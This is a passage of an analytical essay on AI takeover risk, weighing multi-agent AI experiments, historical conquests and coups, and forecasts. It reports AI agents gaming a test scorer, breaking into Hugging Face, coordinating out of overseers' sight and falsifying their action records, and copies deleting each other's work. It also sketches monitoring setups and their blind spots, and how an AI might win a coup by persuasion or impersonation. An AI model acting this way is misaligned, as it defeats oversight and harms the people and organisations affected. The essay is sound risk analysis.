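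Groups tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was little left to gain and the overhead of coordinating stayed the same. Office tasks were an exception, as the best groups did slightly better even though a single agent succeeded 63% of the time. Still, the pattern suggests that a group that helps with a task today may become unnecessary once a better model can do that task alone.

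These experiments are weak evidence about a takeover because four copies had to share one agent's allowance of steps, whereas an AI with access to a large data centre could give every copy as many steps as it needed. The experiments show that dividing a fixed amount of work among copies can easily make the result worse, but not that adding a thousand full-time copies would. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

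Larger groups run into problems that barely affect a group of four. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares adding agents to expanding a firm, which can benefit from growth at first and suffer from it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar turning point in groups of agents that build software applications. (The title refers to a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.) Up to about eight agents, each additional agent reduced the number of tokens used per agent. In larger groups, the number rose again as coordination took up more of the work.

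Eight is therefore the most efficient team size per agent on those tasks, but larger teams may be useful too. A company in a hurry might sensibly pay for 80 agents if they finished much sooner. Still, the study's result is a reason not to treat the number of copies as a measure of what they can achieve, because the last 72 agents would add less per token than the first eight.

### Large groups at work

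Many copies of Claude worked together to convert Bun to the programming language Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, ran the project alone. His company belongs to Anthropic, which develops Claude, so he isn't a neutral witness. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 50 automated workflows converted 535,496 lines of code over 11 days. At the busiest time, four workflows ran at once, each with 16 copies, for a total of about 64.

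The copies did not organise themselves well at first. About two minutes after Sumner started them on all 1,448 files, they began hiding or deleting each other's unfinished changes. He stopped this by forbidding the commands that caused it. The work was then too slow, so he divided it among four separate versions of the project. When the copies later started writing long excuses for doubtful code, he added a rule that reviewers must reject such code, and the problem disappeared within hours.

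Sumner's copies also had little need to talk to each other. He had settled the main questions beforehand in a three-hour conversation with Claude, which wrote the decisions down in a guide for every copy to follow. Two other copies then reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the changes, not the reasons for them, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In Sumner's experience, a copy is biased towards accepting code it has written, just as a person would be.

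He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Finishing in 11 days would take about 100 engineers, even if they lost nothing by dividing the work, so one engineer with 64 copies apparently did the work of 100 people.

However, each copy got much less done in an hour than an engineer would. If all 64 copies ran day and night, they used nearly 17,000 hours, while three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, so each hour of a copy's work replaced only about 21 minutes of an engineer's. Much of this gap probably came from the reviewing, which used at least two copies for every one that wrote code.

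The conversion introduced 19 known faults, all since corrected. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. Presumably the copy that wrote the code and both reviewers missed these faults, and the tests didn't catch them. A shared blind spot would produce this result, but human programmers could easily miss such faults too.

Few large projects suit copies as well as this one did. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, the work was already split into files, and more than a million automatic checks could show whether the work had succeeded. Nobody was trying to stop the copies, and Sumner could correct their mistakes.

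Anthropic runs far more agents in its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. It also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Soni notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

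These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the agents worked together. Thirty thousand agents that each help an employee with a separate problem are more like a large supply of assistants than a team. METR researchers estimated that the speed of AI development at Anthropic had doubled, which is a large effect but much smaller than the number of agents might suggest. This may be partly because experiments also need computing power, and more agents don't make a training run finish sooner.

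Anthropic has described a future in which 100-person companies do the work of 100,000-person organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Each person would have to direct copies that did the work of 1,000 people. Sumner achieved about a tenth of that for 11 days, on a task that was extremely easy to divide and check.

People can't watch 30,000 agents directly. Anthropic automatically screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines records of agents' past actions and selects about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of those. This system should also detect behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which matters because each step of a group's plan might look harmless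 by itself. But more checking of the same kind would help very little if the checking systems have the same blind spots as the agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The strongest evidence that AI agents can organise themselves comes from an unintended incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says that it was testing several models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards, and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. The three investigators worked for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report.

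On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, which required them to exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some, usually those accidentally given impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages through a shared system that supplied them with software. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using an improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 had joined and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

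The agents were trying to get the test's automatic scorer to pass them on tasks they couldn't do. They found working login details for Hugging Face on the internet, which gave them a chance to look for clues about how the scorer worked. On 11 July they got into the company's servers, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help each other.

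In some respects this was real teamwork. One agent became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. The agents invented signals for claiming a job or telling others to stop. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left to take on these experiments. Few human employees would give up their own success so readily for colleagues they had met a day earlier. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

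The team was also badly run in some respects. The coordinator complained about duplicated work, and agents sometimes disagreed over shared equipment. Far more seriously, the agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also read their records to see how they had got the answer, and would disqualify them for cheating. Most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack went into getting round this supposed check, and the attack grew out of that work.

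Many agents shared this error, and adding more didn't correct it. Communication helped spread it, because an early member of the board passed the assumption on to the future coordinator. Some agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and others ran the research model, so they were not even all copies of the same model. A group of people who had read the same paper might have made the same mistake, but among 1,200 people somebody would probably have tried handing in an answer to see what happened.

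Two different models worked together without being told to, which supports Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would join forces against humans. But both came from OpenAI, the agents had nearly identical goals, and they weren't trying to gain control of anything beyond their test results. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched also never used the board. Keeping agents apart therefore seems to have been an effective precaution where the separation held.

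### Who the agents had to beat

The agents first had to get past OpenAI's own precautions. OpenAI had several chances to stop them beforehand. According to its technical report, agents had already used the same shared system to communicate in May and had caused it to fail in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs or failed to act on them. This shows that an organisation with many experts may not use them in time, but not that the agents outwitted experts who were trying to contain them.

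Their second opponent was Hugging Face's staff, who had no reason to expect an attack from OpenAI's test agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the agents had entered the company's main systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

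The defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. By the morning of 12 July many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators, and the rest had found little that would help them with the scorer. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply a day before the company shut the agents out. An AI running on servers it controlled might not have stopped then. But these agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could have ended every run at once if it had known what they were doing.

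Breaking into one organisation is much weaker evidence of superhuman ability than beating an expert team that expects an attack. An attacker needs only one weakness, while the staff have to protect everything and keep the business running. Groups of far fewer than 700 human criminals also break into well-defended companies. A warned team could have replaced exposed login details, disconnected its most important machines and watched for unusual activity. The incident hardly tested how well the agents could respond to such defences. It also provides no human result for comparison. To test the team standard, someone would have to give a group of experienced human attackers the same access and the same five days, and see whether they got further.

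Agents that can alter their own records would make such an attack harder to detect. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified steps, in which the record showed a different command from the one the agent ran. The falsifications were small, and when agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But if agents wanted to deceive a company's staff, the same kind of falsification would make it harder for the company to supervise thousands of them through their records.

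One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot", and possibly the last one. That seems reasonable given how readily the agents cooperated, because nobody had asked them to form a group or choose a coordinator. It is less convincing as a description of their strength. Over several days, hundreds of agents broke into a company that wasn't expecting them, but they didn't find what they were looking for, and their main reason for looking was mistaken.

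## Small groups that took control of larger societies

Groups of a few hundred people have gained control of societies thousands of times as large, although none of their members was superhuman at anything. Some were foreign conquerors, and others were officers who overthrew their own governments. Seizing control therefore doesn't always require more power than everyone else combined, so an AI might be able to take over without meeting the civilization standard.

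### Three conquests

Kokotajlo, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), describes three European campaigns of the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. On his way there he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him in the capital, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. The capital then rebelled, the emperor died, and the Spaniards fled with heavy losses. They returned in 1521 with an enormous allied army and captured the city.

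Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war. He promised he came in peace, ambushed the emperor at their first meeting, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Spaniards then allied with some Inca generals, took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco.

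Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control Indian Ocean trade for Portugal by seizing its most important ports rather than whole empires. In several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder. Kokotajlo considers the plan complete by 1513, which is a little generous because Afonso failed to take Aden that year and didn't secure Hormuz until 1515.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
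|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final assault | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final assault | Inca generals and their followers | Local forces in many battles |
| Time taken | A little over two years | 40 years for full control | About seven years |
| Disease | Smallpox, from 1520 | An epidemic under way when he arrived | No significant part |

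Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience with this kind of conquest and their opponents didn't. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa. The conquerors won even though they knew little about the places they invaded and often fought each other.

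Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with modest advantages can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, so an AI might not need godlike technology either, only better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and propaganda. It might also advise one human faction and become the real ruler by the time that faction had beaten the others. He says that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading some history books hadn't changed his opinion.

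Experience can also help defenders. In the 1850s Japan was far behind the Western powers in technology, but its leaders knew what had happened to China, and the country modernised without losing its independence. Nobody, including the AI, has experience of an AI takeover. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for the AI's lack of experience. Humans can get some warning of how AI agents behave by studying incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

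### Whose conquest it was

Many historians now reject the question of how a few Spaniards defeated great empires. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, calls this question misleading because the Spaniards fought as part of large and complicated alliances. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, first published in 2003, Restall argues that Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war among themselves, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. He later regretted even the phrase "native allies", since local leaders had often brought the Spaniards into their alliances.

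By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan, and the two sides may have been about the same size. According to Dyck, the historian Stefan Rinke describes the fall of the city as the climax of a larger regional war. Peoples such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found the Spaniards useful, and some lived better for a short time after their old rulers fell.

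Kokotajlo also says that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy, so this doesn't refute him, but it changes what the victory of 1521 is evidence for. It isn't surprising that an army of perhaps 100,000 defeated another of similar size, but it is surprising that the Spaniards, rather than the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling both sides. Establishing that rule took much longer than two years, and the Spaniards had settlers and reinforcements arriving from across the Atlantic. Restall argues that the conquest was still incomplete at the end of the century. In Guatemala the Kaqchikels, a Maya people, fought beside the Spaniards and later rebelled against them twice.

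British rule in India began with a similar bargain. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal after arranging for the commander of the ruler's army, Mir Jafar, to change sides. Mir Jafar became ruler, but the company soon held the real power.

An AI might follow the same route if a government or company believed it was using the AI against a rival. To become indispensable to one side, the AI would only need to be more useful than the alternatives. It would then have to keep its position once its allies no longer needed it, as the Spaniards did and many hired armies and foreign advisers failed to do.

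### Disease and the civilization behind the conquerors

The main criticism of Kokotajlo's post was that it underrated disease. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* says that smallpox contributed to the collapse of Aztec resistance, and that the Indigenous population of North America may have fallen by up to 90% after Europeans arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fled the city. It also struck Cortés's allies, and the defenders still had a huge army for the final battle. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's success.

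Kokotajlo also argues that disease wouldn't change the conclusion much. If an empire had 10,000 times as many people as the invading force and lost 90% of them, it would still have 1,000 times as many. His critics answer that a society that loses so many people may also lose its chain of command, and so nearly all of its ability to fight. Both sides use a figure that is too high for the conquests themselves, since most of the population loss came in the following decades. Disease was probably important in Mexico and Peru, but not the main cause of either victory. The safest reading is that small forces do best against societies already in crisis. An AI could wait for such a crisis or perhaps cause one.

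Technology may have mattered more than Kokotajlo allows. Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had faced steel swords or cavalry before, and small groups of horsemen could scatter thousands of foot soldiers. In the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese had ships that carried heavy guns and could sail across the world. But Dyck notes that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. When opponents can erase an advantage by copying it, the attacker has to win quickly. An AI's advantage in software might be of this kind.

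The conquerors also relied on the civilization they came from, because 500 people could never have developed ocean-going ships, cannons and steel armour by themselves. The claim to represent a powerful king probably helped Cortés and Pizarro to meet the emperors. Kokotajlo writes that the conquerors mostly won without support from home, and Spain and Portugal did send only a small part of their forces. But many of the Spaniards who fought for Cortés at Tenochtitlan had arrived with a force his Spanish enemies had sent to arrest him.

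These cases suggest that the members of a small group don't need to be superhuman to take control of a larger society if they can draw on knowledge and equipment their opponents lack. This fits Grace's argument that human power comes mainly from accumulated knowledge. An AI would know most of what humanity has written down, but so would the people it was fighting, and they would own the factories. It would have a comparable advantage only if it had discovered things nobody else knew.

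### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose only cases that support him. He says the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so the Spanish had no other empire of that size to fail against. He also predicted from the cases of Cortés and Pizarro that there must have been a third such conqueror around that time, and only then found Afonso.

But many similar expeditions failed. Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, set out in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. According to Dyck's review of a book by George Lovell on the expedition, Alvarado made a disastrous crossing of the snow-covered Andes, then found that another Spaniard, Diego de Almagro, had already founded a city at Quito. The Welsers, a family of German bankers, began governing Venezuela in 1528 and had lost it by 1556. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the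 coast of Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived.

Alvarado had much the same equipment and experience as Cortés, so those advantages didn't guarantee success. One success is enough to establish Kokotajlo's claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, but given the failures, we can't estimate from his three cases how likely success is. A kingdom could send another expedition after a disaster, whereas a misaligned AI whose attempt failed might never get a second chance.

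Whether a society had a single ruler mattered too. Cortés and Pizarro both captured an emperor whose subjects were used to obeying him. The Maya had no single ruler to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. Humanity doesn't act as one and has no single ruler either, though a single country may have a commander whose orders everyone follows.

### Coups as coordination problems

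Taking over a country from the inside requires much less force than conquering it. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups. About half of the attempts succeeded. He found that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia had at least one attempt in that period (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

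Singh argues that a coup is usually a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. It is usually not a battle that the stronger side wins, or an election among officers that the more popular side wins. Officers don't want to start a civil war or be on the losing side, so they support whoever they expect to win. The plotters therefore need to convince the army that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact".

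A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer loses an amount L if he backs the losing side, whichever side that is. Helping the plotters costs him a further D, because he dislikes them. He does better by joining the coup if

p > 1/2 + D / (2L)

where p is the chance that it succeeds. If L is 10 and D is 1, he joins once he thinks the chance is above 55%. An officer who likes the plotters just as much (D is −1) joins at 45%. Their politics barely affect what they do, but a convincing broadcast that raises p from 20% to 70% wins over both.

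This is why plotters try to capture the main radio or television station. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes Singh's advice that they use the broadcast to announce that the important commanders have already joined, rather than to justify themselves. Singh also finds that coups led by senior generals are the most likely to succeed, and that civilians and street protests rarely matter. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more military power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded people that troops were deserting the coup, and the plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey them. The plotters called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup soon collapsed.

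Some of this evidence has other explanations. In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) points out that senior generals may succeed because they command more troops, not because people find them more credible. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that his data leave out coups before 1950. In one such coup attempt, in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. For officers who thought his authority was divine, D was now larger than L, so under the formula above, no chance of success would have persuaded them to join.

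Orbach also thinks that a single broadcast matters less than it used to. The officers who tried to overthrow Turkey's government in 2016 captured a television station and announced that they had won, but President Erdoğan used a phone to address the country, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh instead argues, on WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, that the broadcast wasn't credible. A newsreader read out an anonymous statement, so nobody knew which commanders supported it. Both explanations are plausible, and the plotters' failure to silence Erdoğan is consistent with both.

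Coups are better evidence than the conquests because researchers have tried to count the failures, but the 50% success rate is easy to misread. *Coups and regimes* notes that plotters wouldn't act without some assurance of success, so the data miss plots that people abandoned or the police discovered. If there were nine of those for every attempt, only 5% of all plots would succeed. The rate also varies by country, from none of 13 attempts in Venezuela to nine of 13 in Haiti. Powell and Thyne, who maintain another widely used list, count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, which is far short of irreversible control.

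The plotters had little need to be cleverer than other officers because they already had rank, troops and colleagues who took their orders seriously. An AI would have none of these unless people gave them to it. Its skill at persuasion might still be useful. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effects on political opinions faded within months, but the outcome of a coup can depend on what a few dozen officers believe for one afternoon. An AI could imitate commanders' voices and send each officer different evidence that the others had joined. This would work less well on officers who knew about the tactic and insisted on meeting in person, but having to meet in person would also make it harder for the government's defenders to coordinate.

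### Coups with loyal machines

Plotters normally depend on many people who could refuse to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) write in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to stay in power. They argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence and let a small group, or even one person, seize a country. They expect the plotters to be heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies, and think it could happen even in an established democracy.

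Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people trust, including military systems. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI, giving them an enormous advantage in planning, hacking and designing weapons.

The Soviet plotters of 1991 called off their attack because they doubted that their soldiers would carry it out. Robots built to obey the plotters would have removed that doubt, and would have attacked without waiting to see which side was winning. In Singh's terms, plotters with enough such robots could fight the coup as a battle and would no longer have to solve the coordination problem. They would still need enough robots to defeat any human troops who opposed them, and no country has yet replaced most of its soldiers with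 robots.

Loyal AI would also make a plot easier to hide, because a few people could instruct AI systems to do the work of hackers, planners and technicians. If, for illustration, each participant had a 2% chance of reporting the plot, it would stay secret less than 2% of the time with 200 participants and about 90% of the time with five.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. In the most familiar, plotters take over an existing army that uses AI. A private group could instead build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other limits on his power. The leader's route needs the fewest weapons because he already holds office. It could also be the slowest, which would give opponents more time to react.

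A small group using AI to seize power would need less from it than most arguments about AI takeover assume. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Such systems would be superhuman compared with single people in those few fields, and many copies working together might also surpass expert teams. The machines that replace soldiers and officials could be worse at the job than people, as long as they work and obey. The plotters supply the authority, money and computers, which an AI acting alone would have to steal or earn.

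A coup of this kind works only if the AI does what the plotters want, while an AI takeover happens because the AI has goals of its own. Better methods of making AI obedient would therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover but could make a human coup easier. AI systems that refused illegal orders would help prevent coups, but someone would have to decide which orders they should treat as illegal and check that nobody had secretly changed those rules.

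A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who stages an AI-enabled coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotter has to trust AI systems to seize the country, and can't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. If the AI handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that it was obedient, but a misaligned AI might do the same and wait to take power later, since the new ruler would have removed many of the people who could have stopped it.

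Taking over one country wouldn't give an AI control of the world. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If an AI had to stage a separate coup in each of them, with the usual 50% chance every time, it would succeed in all nine only about 0.2% of the time. But the attempts wouldn't be independent. Success in the United States would give the AI many of the world's best chips and a powerful army to use against the others, but it would also warn the other eight governments, which could then disconnect their own AI systems.

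## How the choice of standard changes risk estimates

An estimate of takeover risk usually combines a forecast of when AI will be capable enough with a judgement about what it could then do. The result is unreliable if the forecast is for an AI that outperforms individual people and the judgement is about one that outperforms all of human civilization. Few published estimates state which standard they use, so readers have to work it out from the definitions.

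### Carlsmith's calculation

Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made one of the most detailed estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divides the risk by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build advanced AI that makes plans and understands what power would bring it | 65% | 65% |
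| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some AI systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing how good the future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

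The first premise uses a limited form of the individual standard. An AI, which may consist of many smaller systems, counts as advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith set this threshold low on purpose. He thinks that an AI would have to reach it to be dangerous, but that some AIs could reach it without being much of a threat, even in large numbers. He says he hasn't heard of a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

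In the fifth premise, AI systems are up against all of humanity. Carlsmith gives this premise a probability of only 40%, although by then the systems have done about six times as much damage as Hurricane Katrina. He points out that an AI could be far better than the best individual workers and still lose to the best human groups, which would have the best technology and perhaps loyal AI. But the premise doesn't strictly require AI to meet the civilization standard, because people might respond too late, or many AI systems might together take power without any one becoming dominant. The 40% therefore reflects uncertainty about both how far AI will go beyond the first threshold and how far it would need to go.

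Someone could use the civilization standard in the first premise without changing the total. Suppose only an AI that met that standard could disempower humanity, the chance of having one by 2070 was 32.5%, and its power-seeking had an 80% chance of succeeding. These invented figures are half of Carlsmith's first probability and double his fifth, so the product is still 5.1% if the other four stay the same. But combining his 65% with the new 80% gives 10.3%, and combining the new 32.5% with his 40% gives 2.6%. Mixing standards can double or halve an estimate even if each number is right for its own definition.

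In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, and he may well have changed several premises. Greater confidence that advanced AI is coming wouldn't have been enough by itself, because raising the first premise to 100% and keeping his other original figures gives only 7.9%. To reach 10% by changing a single premise, he would have had to raise the third or the fifth from 40% to about 78%.

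AI has now outperformed elite debaters and top programmers, so a reader might put Carlsmith's first premise close to 100%, although his definition requires AI that can almost fully automate such work. With his other figures unchanged, that would raise his overall risk estimate by less than three percentage points. The evidence about individuals matters much more if it also changes the reader's view of how AI would do against organised opponents.

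Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on his exact numbers. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worried that a long list of premises lowers the total, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. The shorter version may reduce that bias, but its last premise goes directly from AI systems in use to a catastrophe for humanity, which makes it harder to see where the argument changes whom the AI systems are up against.

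### What the surveys date

Most surveys about the future of AI ask when it will reach the individual standard or something lower. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of published AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimates were a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

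The phrase "every task" most naturally suggests a comparison with the worker who does each task, but some respondents may have been thinking of tasks that take a team, such as designing an airliner. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do all human occupations. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027, gives the median answer as 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for all tasks. 80,000 Hours finds this puzzling, because an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. Respondents may have expected people to keep some jobs that machines could do better, such as being a priest, or they may not have thought carefully about the questions. If this change of wording moves the answer by 69 years, it isn't safe to use the 2047 date for an AI that beats all of civilization.

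Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 with a lower threshold. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it can cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In an occupation with a million members, up to 100,000 might still be better than the AI. Like Bostrom's baselines, the survey fixes human performance at a past date, in this case 2025.

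The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone doesn't arrive this century. Combining the experts' two answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. A footnote in the same article describes the milestone as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, which is the individual standard and a higher threshold than the 90th percentile.

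The forecasting website Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, one of which involves robotic manipulation. In February 2026 its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. 80,000 Hours criticises the definition as too strict, because an AI might be able to do most remote jobs but fail on the robotics. It also considers the definition too loose, because no condition covers long projects or original science, so an AI might pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

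Samotsvety (2023), a group of successful forecasters, changed the Metaculus definition to require that judges, trying in good faith, can't tell the AI from a human in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. Access to experts makes this more like a team standard, though the AI only has to match the person, not outperform an organised group. The forecasters put the chance of such an AI by 2030 at about 28%. A table in 80,000 Hours' review lists their definition as the same as Metaculus's, so its readers won't see this difference.

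| Survey or forecast | What the AI must do | Forecast | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 | Individual, or team for some tasks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional at most tasks in each non-physical job | 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Below individual |
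| Metaculus, February 2026 | Meet four conditions, including robotic manipulation | 50% by 2033 | Probably below individual |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | Pass for a top-5% human who can consult experts | About 28% by 2030 | Weak form of team |

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because who makes a forecast and when can matter as much as the definition they use. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance that AI would meet the Metaculus definition by 2048. In 2026, Metaculus users gave the same chance for 2029.

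None of these surveys collected separate estimates of the chance of a takeover for each standard. The closest question, from the Forecasting Research Institute, was about AI's overall impact by 2040. Experts gave an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans, but such an impact could leave people in control. It would be better to ask respondents for the chance of a takeover within five years, first for an AI that beats every individual but not the best teams, then for one that beats the best teams, and then for one that beats civilization. The answers would show whether people disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how hard it would be to take over.

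### An example with invented numbers

Without such a survey, we can only use invented numbers to illustrate how much the choice of standard might matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a misaligned AI meets the individual standard and attempts a takeover before people have adequate protections ready. Suppose the chance is 10% for the team standard and 5% for the civilization standard. The chances get smaller because AI may never reach the higher standards, and because people have more time to prepare if it does.

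Also assume that an attempt succeeds if the AI meets the standard that a takeover requires, and fails otherwise. Nobody knows which standard that is, so a person has to divide their confidence among the three. If the shares are *i*, *t* and *c*, the risk is

R = 20% × i + 10% × t + 5% × c

| View of what a takeover requires | Individual | Team | Civilization | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, leaning towards the higher standards | 20% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
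| Probably civilization | 0% | 20% | 80% | 6% |
| Probably individual | 60% | 30% | 10% | 15.5% |

Three people with these views could agree about how quickly AI will improve and how often it will be misaligned, and disagree only about how hard a takeover would be. Even so, the highest of their estimates is about 2.6 times the lowest. Carlsmith's low and high guesses differ by a factor of about 40, so settling which standard a takeover requires would still leave most of that uncertainty.

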